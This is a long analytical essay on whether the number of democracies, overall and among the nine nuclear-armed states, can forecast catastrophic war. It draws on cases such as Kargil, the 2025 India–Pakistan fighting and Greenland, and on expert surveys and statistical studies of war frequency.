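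The collapse of communism probably caused both the spread of democracy and the rise in conflict in the 1990s. It allowed many countries to hold free elections, and the breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia left governments and armed groups fighting over new borders. Most of the fighting was within states, and the dyadic claim does not predict that elections will end civil wars. The 1990s are therefore stronger evidence against a general link between democracy and peace than against democratic peace theory itself.

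Another possibility is that moving either towards or away from democracy raises the risk of conflict. International IDEA finds that countries with some democratic procedures, but without real political competition or enforceable rights, have been in conflict more often, both internally and with other states, than full autocracies or well-functioning democracies. Many autocracies moved up into this middle group in the 1990s, and the organisation argues that democratic decline is now pushing more countries down into it.

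Freedom House's data do not fit the second half of this argument well. Its group of Partly Free countries has shrunk substantially since 2005, mainly because so many have become Not Free. But the number of electoral democracies in V-Dem's data has risen from 46 to 56 since 2009, as liberal democracies lost some of their safeguards. Whether the dangerous middle is growing therefore depends on which countries are counted in it. V-Dem's group includes Portugal, which is in much less danger than Pakistan.

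Democratic decline and conflict have both increased since 2010, so they would be correlated even if they were unconnected. The relationship was different in the 1990s, and anyone who uses the recent correlation as evidence for the indicator needs to explain why it should hold in the future when it failed then.

### Kargil, 1999

The dyadic claim is only about pairs of democracies, so a few difficult cases can test it more directly than worldwide trends can. The hardest case is probably the war between India and Pakistan in the Kargil district. Pakistani soldiers crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied mountain posts on the Indian side. India discovered them in May 1999 and spent about two months driving them out with infantry, artillery and air strikes. Its pilots had orders not to cross the line. The Correlates of War Project counts the fighting as an interstate war.

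The classification depends on which year's score a researcher uses, because Pakistan had a coup that October. Polity put Pakistan above the usual cutoff for democracy for 1998 and far below it for 1999. The 1998 score, which makes this a war between two democracies, is the better one to use, because a coup in October can't explain a war that ended in July.

Defenders of the theory can argue that Pakistan was not a constitutional democracy even before the coup. The army planned the operation, and Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif later said its commanders had not properly informed him, which the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, disputed. If Sharif's account is right, the case supports the institutional arguments, since the people who started the war did not answer to voters. Sharif, the elected leader, agreed to withdraw after meeting President Clinton in Washington on 4 July.

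Critics can reply that this defence is too convenient. Sharif had won a contested election by a large majority two years earlier, and control of the army is not a criterion for democracy in most datasets. Anyone who excludes Pakistan for this reason should apply the same test to every peaceful pair in the data, which would remove some of the evidence for the democratic peace. Kargil is most fairly read as an exception to the claim about electoral democracies, but probably not to the claim about constitutional ones.

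### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India began attacking on 7 May, and Pakistan struck back. The Week's *2025 saw most wars since WWII* (2026) describes India's targets as "terror launchpads and military sites". Both countries used missiles, drones and combat aircraft until a ceasefire on 10 May. The fighting was an interstate conflict by Uppsala's rules, but far fewer than 1,000 people died, so it was not a war by the Correlates of War Project's rules.

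It went further than Kargil in one way, because India struck targets deep inside Pakistan instead of keeping to the disputed area. The death toll is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the episode was, especially since both countries have nuclear weapons.

The case is easier to classify than Kargil. V-Dem calls both countries electoral autocracies, and Freedom House rates both Partly Free. EIU classes India as a flawed democracy but Pakistan as an authoritarian regime. None of these indexes classes both as democracies. V-Dem first classed India as an autocracy in 2021, so its experts cannot have lowered the score because of the fighting.

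A critic could still object that both governments had taken office after multiparty elections in 2024. This objection is stronger for India than for Pakistan, where the most popular opposition leader, Imran Khan, was in prison and his party could not campaign freely. Supporters of the theory have good reason not to count the case as an exception. But it supports the indicator only if India's democratic decline made the fighting more likely. The dispute over Kashmir seems a better explanation, because the two countries also fought in 1965, 1971 and 1999, when India's democracy scores were mostly higher.

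### Greenland

American threats to take Greenland, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, raise the opposite problem. V-Dem scores Denmark among the three most democratic countries in the world and still classes the United States as a democracy. Freedom House rates both countries Free.

In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump refused to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland. He renewed his demand for the island a year later and threatened tariffs on Denmark and other European countries that had sent soldiers there. He then said at Davos that he would not use force, and dropped the tariff threat. The United States and Denmark did not fight. The episode counts as a militarized dispute only if refusing to rule out force is an explicit threat to use it.

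The episode counts against the argument from shared norms, which holds that leaders of democracies expect compromise from each other. In this case, one of them put military pressure on an ally that had offered to negotiate over bases and security. The episode fits the argument of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues better, because in their theory a small democracy has little protection from a much stronger one.

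Supporters of the theory can point out that the pressure stopped short of an attack. Few Americans wanted to take the island by force, and members of Congress from both parties objected, which looks like institutional restraint. But American share prices also fell sharply the day before Trump backed down, as one would expect from Gartzke's theory, and Denmark had the support of its European allies. One case isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

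A quick American victory in Greenland, like those in Grenada and Panama, would probably have caused too few deaths to count as a war, even though one democracy would have seized territory from another. So the claim that democracies do not fight each other could still hold after an event that most people would think clearly refuted its spirit.

If McDonald is right that American protection helps to keep the peace, the damage to the alliance may matter more than the threat itself, and the number of democracies does not reflect that damage.

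### Attacks in 2026

The main American attacks of 2026 were on countries that V-Dem classes as electoral autocracies, so they do not test the dyadic claim, which concerns pairs of democracies. In January, American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and in February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again. Both attacks are further evidence against the monadic claim, since elected governments chose to launch them. They also show that holding elections gives a country little protection when other governments regard those elections as a sham.

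## Does it matter how many nuclear-armed states are democracies?

The case for a narrower indicator, one that counts only the democracies among the nuclear-armed states, is that only nine states could answer an attack by killing millions of people within an hour. Venezuela and Iran could not respond to an American attack that way, because neither has nuclear weapons. If Fiji became a democracy, the worldwide share of democracies would rise, but the chance of a war that kills tens of millions of people would presumably stay the same. That chance might fall a great deal if Russia became a democracy.

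A war between today's major powers would very probably involve some of the nine nuclear-armed states, so there is reason to watch their governments closely even though a large war might not be nuclear.

### Four democracies or five

The table shows how two indexes rate the nine states. The ratings come from Nord and colleagues and from Freedom House's *Countries and Territories*. The last column gives warhead estimates from Kristensen and Korda's (2026) *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. It covers warheads that a state could use and excludes retired ones awaiting dismantlement.

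| State | V-Dem, 2025 | Freedom House, out of 100 | Usable warheads, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Not Free (12) | 4,400 |
| United States | Democracy | Free (81) | 3,700 |
| China | Closed autocracy | Not Free (9) | 620 |
| France | Democracy | Free (89) | 290 |
| Britain | Democracy | Free (92) | 225 |
| India | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free (62) | 190 |
| Pakistan | Electoral autocracy | Partly Free (32) | 170 |
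| Israel | Democracy | Free (73) | 90 |
| North Korea | Closed autocracy | Not Free (3) | 60 |

If "Free" means democratic, both indexes give four democracies, so six of the 36 pairs of nuclear-armed states are democratic. EIU's index counts India as a fifth democracy, which raises the number of democratic pairs to ten.

The drop is less alarming than it sounds, because the four democratic pairs lost are India's with the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and hardly anyone expects a war in any of them. Those four become mixed, while India's pairs with Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea change from mixed to autocratic, so the number of mixed pairs stays at 20.

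### Weighting by warheads

A count of countries gives North Korea, with 60 warheads, the same weight as Russia, with 4,400. One alternative is to measure the share of the world's 9,745 usable warheads that democracies hold. Another is to weight each pair of countries by the product of their arsenals, which gives the most weight to pairs in which both sides are heavily armed. The table shows how reclassifying a single country changes both measures, starting from V-Dem's four democracies.

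| Democracies counted | Democratic pairs | Share of warheads | Weighted pairs: both democracies | Mixed | Both autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's four | 6 | 44% | 8% | 76% | 16% |
| The four and India | 10 | 46% | 10% | 77% | 13% |
| The four without the United States | 3 | 6% | 0.4% | 18% | 82% |
| The four and Russia | 10 | 89% | 69% | 30% | 1% |

With weighting, the argument about India hardly matters, and the classification of the United States matters enormously. V-Dem and Freedom House both still count the country as a democracy, but the Polity project does not. According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*, Polity lowered the American score to 5 in 2020 and wrote in January 2025 that the country was no longer a democracy. (Polity no longer publishes annual updates, so this is a weaker source than the other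 two.)

The third row also shows a problem with the theory behind the indicator. If the United States became an autocracy, most of the weight would move from mixed pairs to autocratic ones. Under the earlier formula, in which mixed pairs are 1.5 times as warlike, the weighted risk of war would fall by about 17 percent, which few people would believe. If mixed and autocratic pairs are equally dangerous, the risk would rise by about 8 percent instead. Researchers haven't settled which assumption is right, so we can't tell from the weighted indicator whether the end of American democracy would make nuclear war more or less likely.

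Multiplying arsenals also gives pairs of states strange weights. The United States and Russia account for 53 percent of the total, while India and Pakistan account for 0.1 percent, even though their combined 360 warheads could kill many millions of people and they exchanged missile strikes last year. Beyond a few hundred warheads, additional ones probably add little to how bad a war would be.

The weighted figures can also change when no country changes regime. The four democracies' share of warheads fell from 44.8 percent in January 2025 to 44.2 percent in January 2026. Most of the drop came from Kristensen and Korda raising their estimate for Russia, largely because they reassessed its shorter-range weapons. They also raised their estimate for China by 20 warheads.

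### The pairs that experts fear

The best evidence on where a nuclear war might start comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 110 experts on the subject and 41 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045.

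The median estimate was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters, or about 0.25 and 0.05 percent a year over roughly twenty years. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1 to 18.5 percent. In a sample of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10 percent.

Participants then divided the risk among several sets of adversaries by how likely each was to be the main cause of such a catastrophe. Each expert had also picked one set to focus on, so the table gives two medians.

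| Adversaries | Experts who picked this set | Other experts | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 25% | 20% | Mixed |
| Korean peninsula | 28% | 20% | Mixed |
| India and Pakistan | 15% | 15% | Two autocracies (V-Dem) or mixed (EIU) |
| China and the United States | 15% | 10% | Mixed |

Israel and Iran formed another set, also mixed, but Iran is not one of the nine nuclear-armed states. None of the feared conflicts is between two democracies, as the dyadic claim would predict, so the count of democratic pairs is not very informative. It could fall from six or ten to zero without directly affecting any of these conflicts, and the conflicts could become far more dangerous while the count stayed the same.

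A nuclear war could also begin with a conflict involving states that have no nuclear weapons and are therefore left out of the count. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and estimated that an invasion would make a nuclear catastrophe about 2.3 times as likely. Taiwan is a democracy without nuclear weapons, as are South Korea and most of Russia's NATO neighbours.

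These estimates shouldn't be taken too literally, because they are hard to reconcile. Multiplying 0.25 by 2.3 implies that more than half of the risk lies in futures in which China invades Taiwan, yet the same group attributed only 10 to 15 percent of the risk to China and the United States. Medians from different groups of respondents don't combine exactly, but that is a large gap. The survey is also from 2024, before India and Pakistan fought in May 2025 and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

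### Does deterrence already keep the peace?

Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make war unlikely whatever kind of government holds them. He reasoned that a state able to strike back after an attack, even with few warheads, can impose losses no rational leader would accept. In Williams and colleagues' survey, participants who thought the risk was low often relied on the same reasoning. If this reasoning is right, joint democracy explains little of the peace among nuclear-armed states.

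Almost no two states have gone to war with each other while both had nuclear weapons, so one can't show from history that democratic pairs are more peaceful. The United States has not fought China since both acquired nuclear weapons, just as it has not fought France.

Statistical studies of deterrence also disagree. Robert Rauchhaus found in 2009 that two nuclear-armed states were much less likely to go to war with each other but more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller found in a 2015 reanalysis that when both states had nuclear weapons, this had no significant effect on whether they went to war. There are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states, and so few wars between them, that both results depend heavily on how researchers treat one or two cases.

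The smaller clashes are the main weakness of the argument from deterrence. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each may feel free to fight below that level, and eventually one may misjudge how far it can go. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in May 2025 India attacked air and missile bases that probably have a role in Pakistan's nuclear forces. Both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. One can read this as a success for deterrence or as a warning, and SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, sees it as a challenge to the logic of deterrence.

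Democracy might matter because deterrence only works if leaders know what is going on. Matt Korda argues in the same statement that, as some nuclear-armed states drift towards authoritarianism, we can no longer assume that their leaders will get accurate information in a crisis or act rationally. This is plausible, since officials who fear a dictator have reason to hide bad news. But elected leaders can be badly informed too. In October 1962, John F. Kennedy's government did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which they could have used against an American invasion.

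Joint democracy probably does more to prevent such crises than to stop them from escalating. Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that Americans worried far more about a handful of North Korean nuclear weapons than about hundreds of British ones. Deterrence can't explain this, because Britain could do much more damage. A false alarm is also less dangerous between countries that don't expect an attack from each other. But the alliance between the United States and Britain would explain Americans' lack of worry about British weapons about as well as democracy does. The same problem arises with France and Israel, which are also democracies on friendly terms with the United States.

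### One person's decision

Launching nuclear weapons requires neither the citizens' consent that Kant relied on nor the slow process of winning political support that Maoz and Russett emphasised. Van Buuren points out in *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* that every American president since 1945 has had sole legal authority to start a nuclear war. Richard Nixon boasted in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead 25 minutes later.

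Other nuclear-armed states aren't very different. According to van Buuren, at most one or two officers could block a leader's order to use nuclear weapons, and a small group of officials makes policy with little involvement from parliaments or courts. India's 1.4 billion people would have no more say than Pakistan's over whether to start a nuclear war. Secrecy also prevents opposition parties from criticising plans, which undermines Schultz's mechanism as well as Kant's.

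Whether a nuclear-armed state is a democracy makes almost no difference to the decision to launch, but it can affect the decisions that come before it. A leader is unlikely to order a nuclear strike without an earlier conflict. The experts in Williams and colleagues' survey thought that fighting between Russia and the United States that killed at least 500 people would triple the risk of a catastrophe. Governments usually take days or weeks to get into that kind of fighting, and during that time legislatures, opposition parties and voters can still object.

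Voters can also demand tougher action. In the Cuban missile crisis, some of Kennedy's advisers wanted whatever was most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while others wanted to keep the risk of nuclear war as low as possible (description quoted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, 2025). Accountability to voters made it harder for Kennedy to do nothing. Congressional elections were two weeks away when he announced the blockade, and Robert Kennedy later wrote that he had told his brother he would have been impeached if he had not acted.

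Participants in the same forecasting survey regarded ending the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons as relatively unimportant for reducing the risk, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), which summarises an article based on the survey. They preferred a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert thought would cut the risk by a quarter. Such a network would work between any two governments, democratic or not.

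### What voters would accept

Surveys suggest that many voters aren't firmly against using nuclear weapons, which weakens one reason an elected leader might still hesitate to use them. In 2013, Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about destroying a terrorist group's nuclear laboratory. Fewer than one in five preferred a nuclear strike when a conventional one would work equally well, but about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

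In a 2017 study, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran in which the United States could either invade and lose 20,000 soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. About 60 percent said they would approve of a bomb that killed 100,000 civilians, and approval was about the same when the number was 2 million. They later ran surveys with Janina Dill in Britain, France and Israel as well, and again found substantial support for nuclear use when it offered a military advantage. These three countries and the United States are the only nuclear-armed states that V-Dem still classes as democracies.

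This weakens the idea that voters reliably restrain leaders, but it doesn't contradict the dyadic claim that democracies rarely fight each other. The targets in these two American scenarios were a terrorist group and an autocracy, and neither could strike back with nuclear weapons. Someone who would approve of bombing Iran may not approve of attacking a country that could destroy New York. Tomz and Weeks's experiments, in which people were less willing to attack a democracy, are more relevant to pairs of democracies, though they involved a conventional military strike.

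### The count since 1945

If the narrower indicator works, dangerous nuclear crises should have been more common when fewer pairs of nuclear-armed states were democratic. The table shows the number of democratic pairs in five years when two nuclear-armed states fought or came close to war. Each state counts as nuclear-armed from its first test, except Israel, which counts from about 1967. Pakistan counts as an autocracy, and India as a democracy until V-Dem's recent downgrade.

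| Year | Crisis | Nuclear-armed states | Democracies | Democratic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Cuban missile crisis | 4 | 3 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 1969 | Soviet–Chinese border clashes | 6 | 4 | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| 1983 | Soviet alarm over a NATO nuclear exercise | 7 | 5 | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| 1999 | Kargil war | 8 | 5 | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| 2025 | India–Pakistan fighting | 9 | 4 | 6 of 36 (17%) |

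The indicator looked best in 1962, when the world probably came closest to nuclear war. This assumes that the United States counts as a democracy at a time when southern states kept most Black citizens from voting. The indicator then stayed the same from 1983 until Pakistan's first tests in 1998, although the danger of war between Washington and Moscow fell dramatically in those years. Comparing only crisis years is crude, but it's hard to see how any other reading of this history would make the count a useful guide.

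Most of the fall since 1983 happened because Pakistan and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. Only the last part happened because India became less democratic. This supports using the indicator, since participants in the forecasting survey saw the spread of nuclear weapons as a major source of risk. If Iran became the tenth nuclear-armed state, the democratic share of pairs would fall from 17 to 13 percent, but if South Korea did instead, the share would rise to 22 percent. The indicator would then show an improvement even though the Korean peninsula, which experts already rank among the most likely places for a nuclear war to start, had gained a second nuclear arsenal.

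Russia's was the one regime change that could have made the count useful. Relations between Russia and the West were much better after the Soviet collapse, when Russia held contested elections, and got worse as it became more autocratic. But the indexes disagree about when, or whether, Russia was a democracy. Polity placed it exactly at the usual cutoff for democracy from 2000 to 2006, mostly during Vladimir Putin's first two terms. Freedom House never rated it Free, and lowered it to Not Free for 2004. Under Polity's classification, the number of democratic pairs would have risen from 10 to 15 of 28 in the year Putin became president.

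## How well could the indicator forecast a catastrophic war?

By Polity's scores, Russia dropped below the usual cutoff for democracy in 2007, and in August 2008 it invaded Georgia. But the drop alone was a weak warning, because many other countries have dropped below the cutoff without attacking anyone. Forecasters in 2008 could also see more direct signs, such as the clashes in South Ossetia that summer.

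To be useful for forecasting, an indicator has to pass three tests:

- It has to move before the war starts, early enough for somebody to act on it.
- It has to separate dangerous years from safe ones. If it looks much the same in both, it doesn't help a forecaster, even if the small difference is real.
- It has to improve on the forecasts people could make without it, for example from past wars, current disputes and the news.

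The spread of democracy has a mixed record as a warning of catastrophic war. In 1991 the political scientist Samuel Huntington divided the modern history of democracy into waves. In his account, democracy had been spreading for decades when the First World War began, so the indicator would have given no warning. Democracy then declined between 1922 and 1942, which would have correctly warned of the Second World War. It declined again between 1958 and 1975. No war between major powers followed, although the Vietnam War killed more than a million people. One correct warning, one miss and one ambiguous case are far too few to estimate how reliable the indicator is.

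### Why a significant variable can predict badly

Suppose democratic pairs of states have a militarized dispute in 0.4 percent of years and other pairs in 1 percent. In 100,000 yearly observations of each kind of pair, a researcher would find about 400 disputes among the democratic pairs and 1,000 among the others, a difference that luck could not plausibly explain. But this hardly helps a forecaster predict which pairs will have a dispute next year. The best guess for every pair is still that it won't have one, and warnings issued for all the other pairs would be wrong 99 percent of the time. *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting*, a comment from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, states that "statistical significance is not an attribute of prediction".

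Another reason is overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. Researchers usually check for this with an out-of-sample test, estimating the model on some of the data and then seeing how well it predicts the rest.

Ward, Siverson and Cao (2007), in *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, ran such a test on the three things that Kantian theorists expect to prevent conflict, namely joint democracy, trade and shared membership of international organisations. They concluded that overfitting was a serious problem in the results that other researchers often cite. Most of the apparent effect of the three variables came from three other sources:

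- Countries that are close together have more disputes.
- Disputes with the same initiator or the same target are related. If a country has started several disputes, that alone is a reason to expect it in others.
- Some dependence involves more than two states, as when two countries share an enemy.

Joint democracy was still associated with fewer disputes once the model included all this, but none of the three Kantian variables added much predictive power. In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) complain that civil war research has similarly produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict will break out.

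The 2007 result suggests that joint democracy is of little use for predicting which disputes will occur next year. It is weaker evidence about whether joint democracy can forecast the overall level of risk, which is what Shulman proposes. Similarly, a town's smoking rate won't help a doctor guess which resident will get lung cancer this year, but it does help predict the number of cases over twenty years. The closest test of Shulman's proposal so far is probably the network study announced in 2015, which, according to UNC, could predict the number of violent conflicts one, five or ten years ahead, though joint democracy contributed little to the prediction.

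### Two models that look ahead

William Nordhaus and two leading defenders of the Kantian peace got a more encouraging result. Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012), in *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, wanted to know whether countries spend more on their armed forces when they face a greater threat. To find out, they had to estimate the threat in advance:

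1. They estimated the chance that each pair of states would have a dispute with deaths, using democracy and trade as well as traditional factors such as distance and relative power.
2. For each country, they added up these chances over all its possible opponents.
3. They then compared the total with what the country spent.

In data on 165 countries from 1950 to 2000, an extra percentage point of estimated risk was associated with about 3 percent more military spending. Governments apparently worry about much the same things that the model uses to estimate risk.

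This is still far from forecasting war. The estimate combines democracy with distance and power, so a good overall result doesn't show how much democracy contributed. In *Forecasting military expenditure*, Tobias Böhmelt and Vincenzo Bove tested how accurately the model could forecast spending, and it did less well. They found that a country's previous spending, institutions and economy were the most helpful predictors, while its security environment mattered less than they had expected.

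The best example of regime type as a forecasting tool comes from domestic politics. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to predict civil wars, mass killings and collapses of democracy two years ahead. With CIA funding, they compared 117 outbreaks of instability with 351 cases in which a country in the same region stayed stable at the time.

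Four variables were enough to classify about 80 percent of cases correctly: regime type, infant mortality, state discrimination against a minority, and armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries. Regime type was the strongest predictor. The most dangerous regimes were partial democracies in which hostile factions treated politics as winner-take-all, with odds of instability about 37 times those of full autocracies. Full democracies did not differ significantly from full autocracies, so a simple count of democracies would have missed most of regime type's predictive value.

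Experts may score a country as factional partly because they have seen political violence there, in which case the model would be using violence to predict violence. When Goldstone and colleagues added separate measures of unrest to the model, the effect of regime type hardly changed.

They also ran an out-of-sample test. For each year from 1995 to 2004, they ranked the world's countries using only earlier data.

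| | Became unstable | Stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of estimated risk | 18 | 233 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 |

About 93 percent of the warnings were therefore false alarms. But a country in the top fifth was about 24 times as likely to become unstable as one outside it (7.2 percent versus 0.3 percent). The list had only about 25 countries a year, few enough that a foreign ministry could reasonably watch them all.

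In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's accuracy had peaked in exactly the years used to test it and had been relatively poor since. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

None of this is evidence that regime type predicts wars between states. The model might be more useful for forecasting the indicator itself, since most of the regime changes it covers are moves from democracy towards autocracy. It also shows how much data a fair test needs. It was tested on 21 outbreaks of instability over ten years, whereas there has been no world war in the eighty years since 1945.

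### What eighty years of peace can prove

Suppose great powers used to go to war with each other about once in fifty years, or a 2 percent chance each year. The chance of eighty years without such a war would be 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20 percent. If the risk fell by half in 1945, the chance would be 0.99⁸⁰, or about 45 percent.

The peace since 1945 is therefore only a little more than twice as likely if the rate of war fell as it is if the rate stayed the same. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the lower rate a probability of about 69 percent. Peace would have to last almost 300 years to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

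The result would barely change if we dated the peace from 1953, on the grounds that American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea. Those 73 years of peace would favour the lower rate by 2.1 to 1 instead of 2.25 to 1.

This evidence is weak, and it doesn't favour democracy over nuclear weapons or American power as the explanation for the peace. Eighty years of peace would have had the same 45 percent chance whichever of the three had halved the risk.

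Recent changes in the indicator are even harder to test. Under the earlier formula, with mixed pairs 1.5 times as warlike as pairs of autocracies, the fall in V-Dem's count of democracies since 2016 raises the expected rate of war by about 5 percent. A risk of 1 percent a year would become 1.05 percent. Telling these two rates apart with odds of 20 to 1 would take more than 200,000 years of data on average, so counting great-power wars could not confirm the recent increase in risk even if the indicator were exactly right.

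### Has war declined at all?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that war has declined since 1945 and that democracy is one of the reasons. His critics think the decline may be luck, mainly because wars differ so much in size.

*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives an average of 93,334 battle deaths for the 38 interstate wars since 1946. The average is misleading because about nine tenths of the deaths occurred in the Korean, Vietnam and Iran-Iraq wars. The same paper finds that a model must include escalation to reproduce the sizes of interstate wars. A war's final size is therefore not settled when it starts, and even a perfect forecast of how many wars will begin would not tell us whether one of them will become a catastrophe.

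War sizes roughly follow a power law, so very large wars are rare, but much less rare than one might expect. Based on estimates by the computer scientist Aaron Clauset, about 30 of every 100 interstate wars that kill at least 10,000 people in battle should kill at least 100,000, nine at least a million, and two or three at least 10 million. A long run of smaller wars is therefore weak evidence that a huge one has become less likely.

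In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset compared the historical record with simulated histories in which the risk of war never changes. He counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were only five such wars from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years, compared with about one every six years before that.

A rough calculation shows why Clauset wasn't convinced by this apparent improvement. His data contain 95 wars, so about 24 are large. If these had fallen at random between 1823 and 2003, the chance of five or fewer in the last 64 years would be about 10 percent. Even that figure overstates the evidence for an improvement, because people chose 1940 as the dividing line after seeing what happened, and that choice puts the Second World War in the violent period. Clauset estimated in 2018 that the peace would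 have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

Other critics reached similar conclusions using different methods. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb studied wars over the past two thousand years and found that the largest ones were so far apart that seventy years without one was little evidence of a decline. Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that wars are as likely as ever to escalate once they start. He found that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War, but saw no long-term decline before that.

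On the other side, Céline Cunen and colleagues analyzed wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and found in 2020 that the distribution of battle deaths had shifted toward less deadly wars. Their best estimate for the date of the shift was 1950, but *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes this estimate as very uncertain, with 1939 and 1965 also likely. *Pi-Change* (2026) also supports a decline, but its method assumed from the start that 1914 and 1939 were plausible turning points, so its support is less independent than it looks.

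Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline only after dividing battle deaths by the world's population. That rate is the right measure of an ordinary person's risk of dying in battle, but not of the risk of a war that kills millions, since a larger world population doesn't reduce the number of people killed.

There is no established decline in large wars for the spread of democracy to explain if Clauset is right. If Cunen and colleagues are right, there is a decline, but its timing doesn't fit democratic peace theory well, because most of the spread of democracy came after 1974, well after all three likely dates for the decline. Nuclear weapons and American leadership fit a change around 1950 better. The conversion of Germany and Japan into democracies also fits, which is a reason to give powerful countries more weight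 than a simple count of democracies does.

### Experts and dispute counts

An alternative to using an indicator is to ask people who follow international politics. The forum writer poppinfresh (2022) spent much of a year reading the research and interviewing about 20 experts for *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. The resulting estimates were about 35 percent for a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and about 10 percent for a war deadlier than the Second World War.

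A 35 percent risk over 78 years is about 0.55 percent a year. Both rates in the calculation above are higher, and would give 79 and 54 percent by 2100. Yet poppinfresh leans towards the view that the risk has not changed since 1945, and gives at least a 30 percent probability that it fell. Estimates like this depend heavily on how one counts past great-power wars, and the spread of democracy can't settle how to count them.

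Larger surveys are more alarming but harder to interpret. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 foreign policy and forecasting specialists, conducted in late 2025 for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. More than 40 percent expected another world war within ten years. That is a share of respondents, which can be very different from a probability. If every respondent put the chance at 45 percent, perhaps none would say they expected a war.

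Expert opinion moves much faster than the number of democracies. The share of respondents who expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years rose from 50 to 70 percent in two years. But those expectations may be wrong. In a long study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that political experts often did no better than simple rules such as assuming current trends would continue.

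Experts' answers also depend on who is asked and how. Among those in the Atlantic Council's survey who expected a world war, 43 percent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the seas around China, and 25 percent named Eastern Europe. Only one respondent named the Korean peninsula, though the specialists in the 2024 nuclear forecasting survey considered it one of the most likely sources of a catastrophe.

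Dispute counts are more objective, and they include far more cases than war counts, so researchers can at least test whether they predict anything. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (2023) examines the time between successive conflicts in a pair of states, treating disputes and wars alike because both grow out of political quarrels. It finds that these intervals also follow a power law. In the simplest version, the risk of a new conflict is inversely proportional to the time since the last one, so a pair that has been at peace for twenty years faces half the risk of a pair at peace for ten. A recent clash is therefore a much better warning of conflict between a particular pair than a change in the world's share of democracies.

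The weakness of dispute counts is that they don't show which disputes will become catastrophic wars. The United States and the Soviet Union had many disputes but never fought a war against each other, while the July crisis of 1914 led from an assassination to a war among most of Europe's great powers in only about five weeks. The standard dispute data also stop in 2014. Uppsala's yearly figures are up to date, but they only include conflicts that have already killed people.

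### Adding up the dangerous pairs

A better approach may be to estimate the risk for each of the few conflicts that could become a very large war, and then add the results. Nathaniel Beck, Gary King and Langche Zeng suggested in 2000 that most causes of war have a tiny effect on most pairs of states, which would be at peace anyway, but a large effect on the few pairs already close to fighting. If so, an average over all pairs would understate the effect on those few.

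For each set of adversaries, the risk of a large-scale war is the chance that fighting starts this year multiplied by the chance that it then grows into a war of that scale. The numbers below are invented.

| Adversaries | Fighting starts | It becomes a large-scale war | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |
| Russia and NATO | 3% | 10% | 0.30% |
| India and Pakistan | 10% | 2% | 0.20% |
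| North and South Korea | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| All others together | – | – | 0.10% |
| Total | | | 1.10% |

The exact chance of at least one such war is one minus the chance of avoiding all of them. When the individual risks are this small, adding them up gives almost the same answer.

Now compare how the total and the number of democracies respond to three events:

- Ten small democracies become autocracies. Suppose this makes war among "all others" a fifth more likely. The total rises only from 1.10 to 1.12 percent, although the number of democracies has fallen sharply.
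- A crisis over Taiwan doubles the chance of fighting between China and the United States. The total rises to 1.50 percent, and the number of democracies stays the same.
- Russia becomes a stable democracy, and its risk of war with NATO falls by nine tenths. The total falls to 0.83 percent, while the number of democracies rises by just one.

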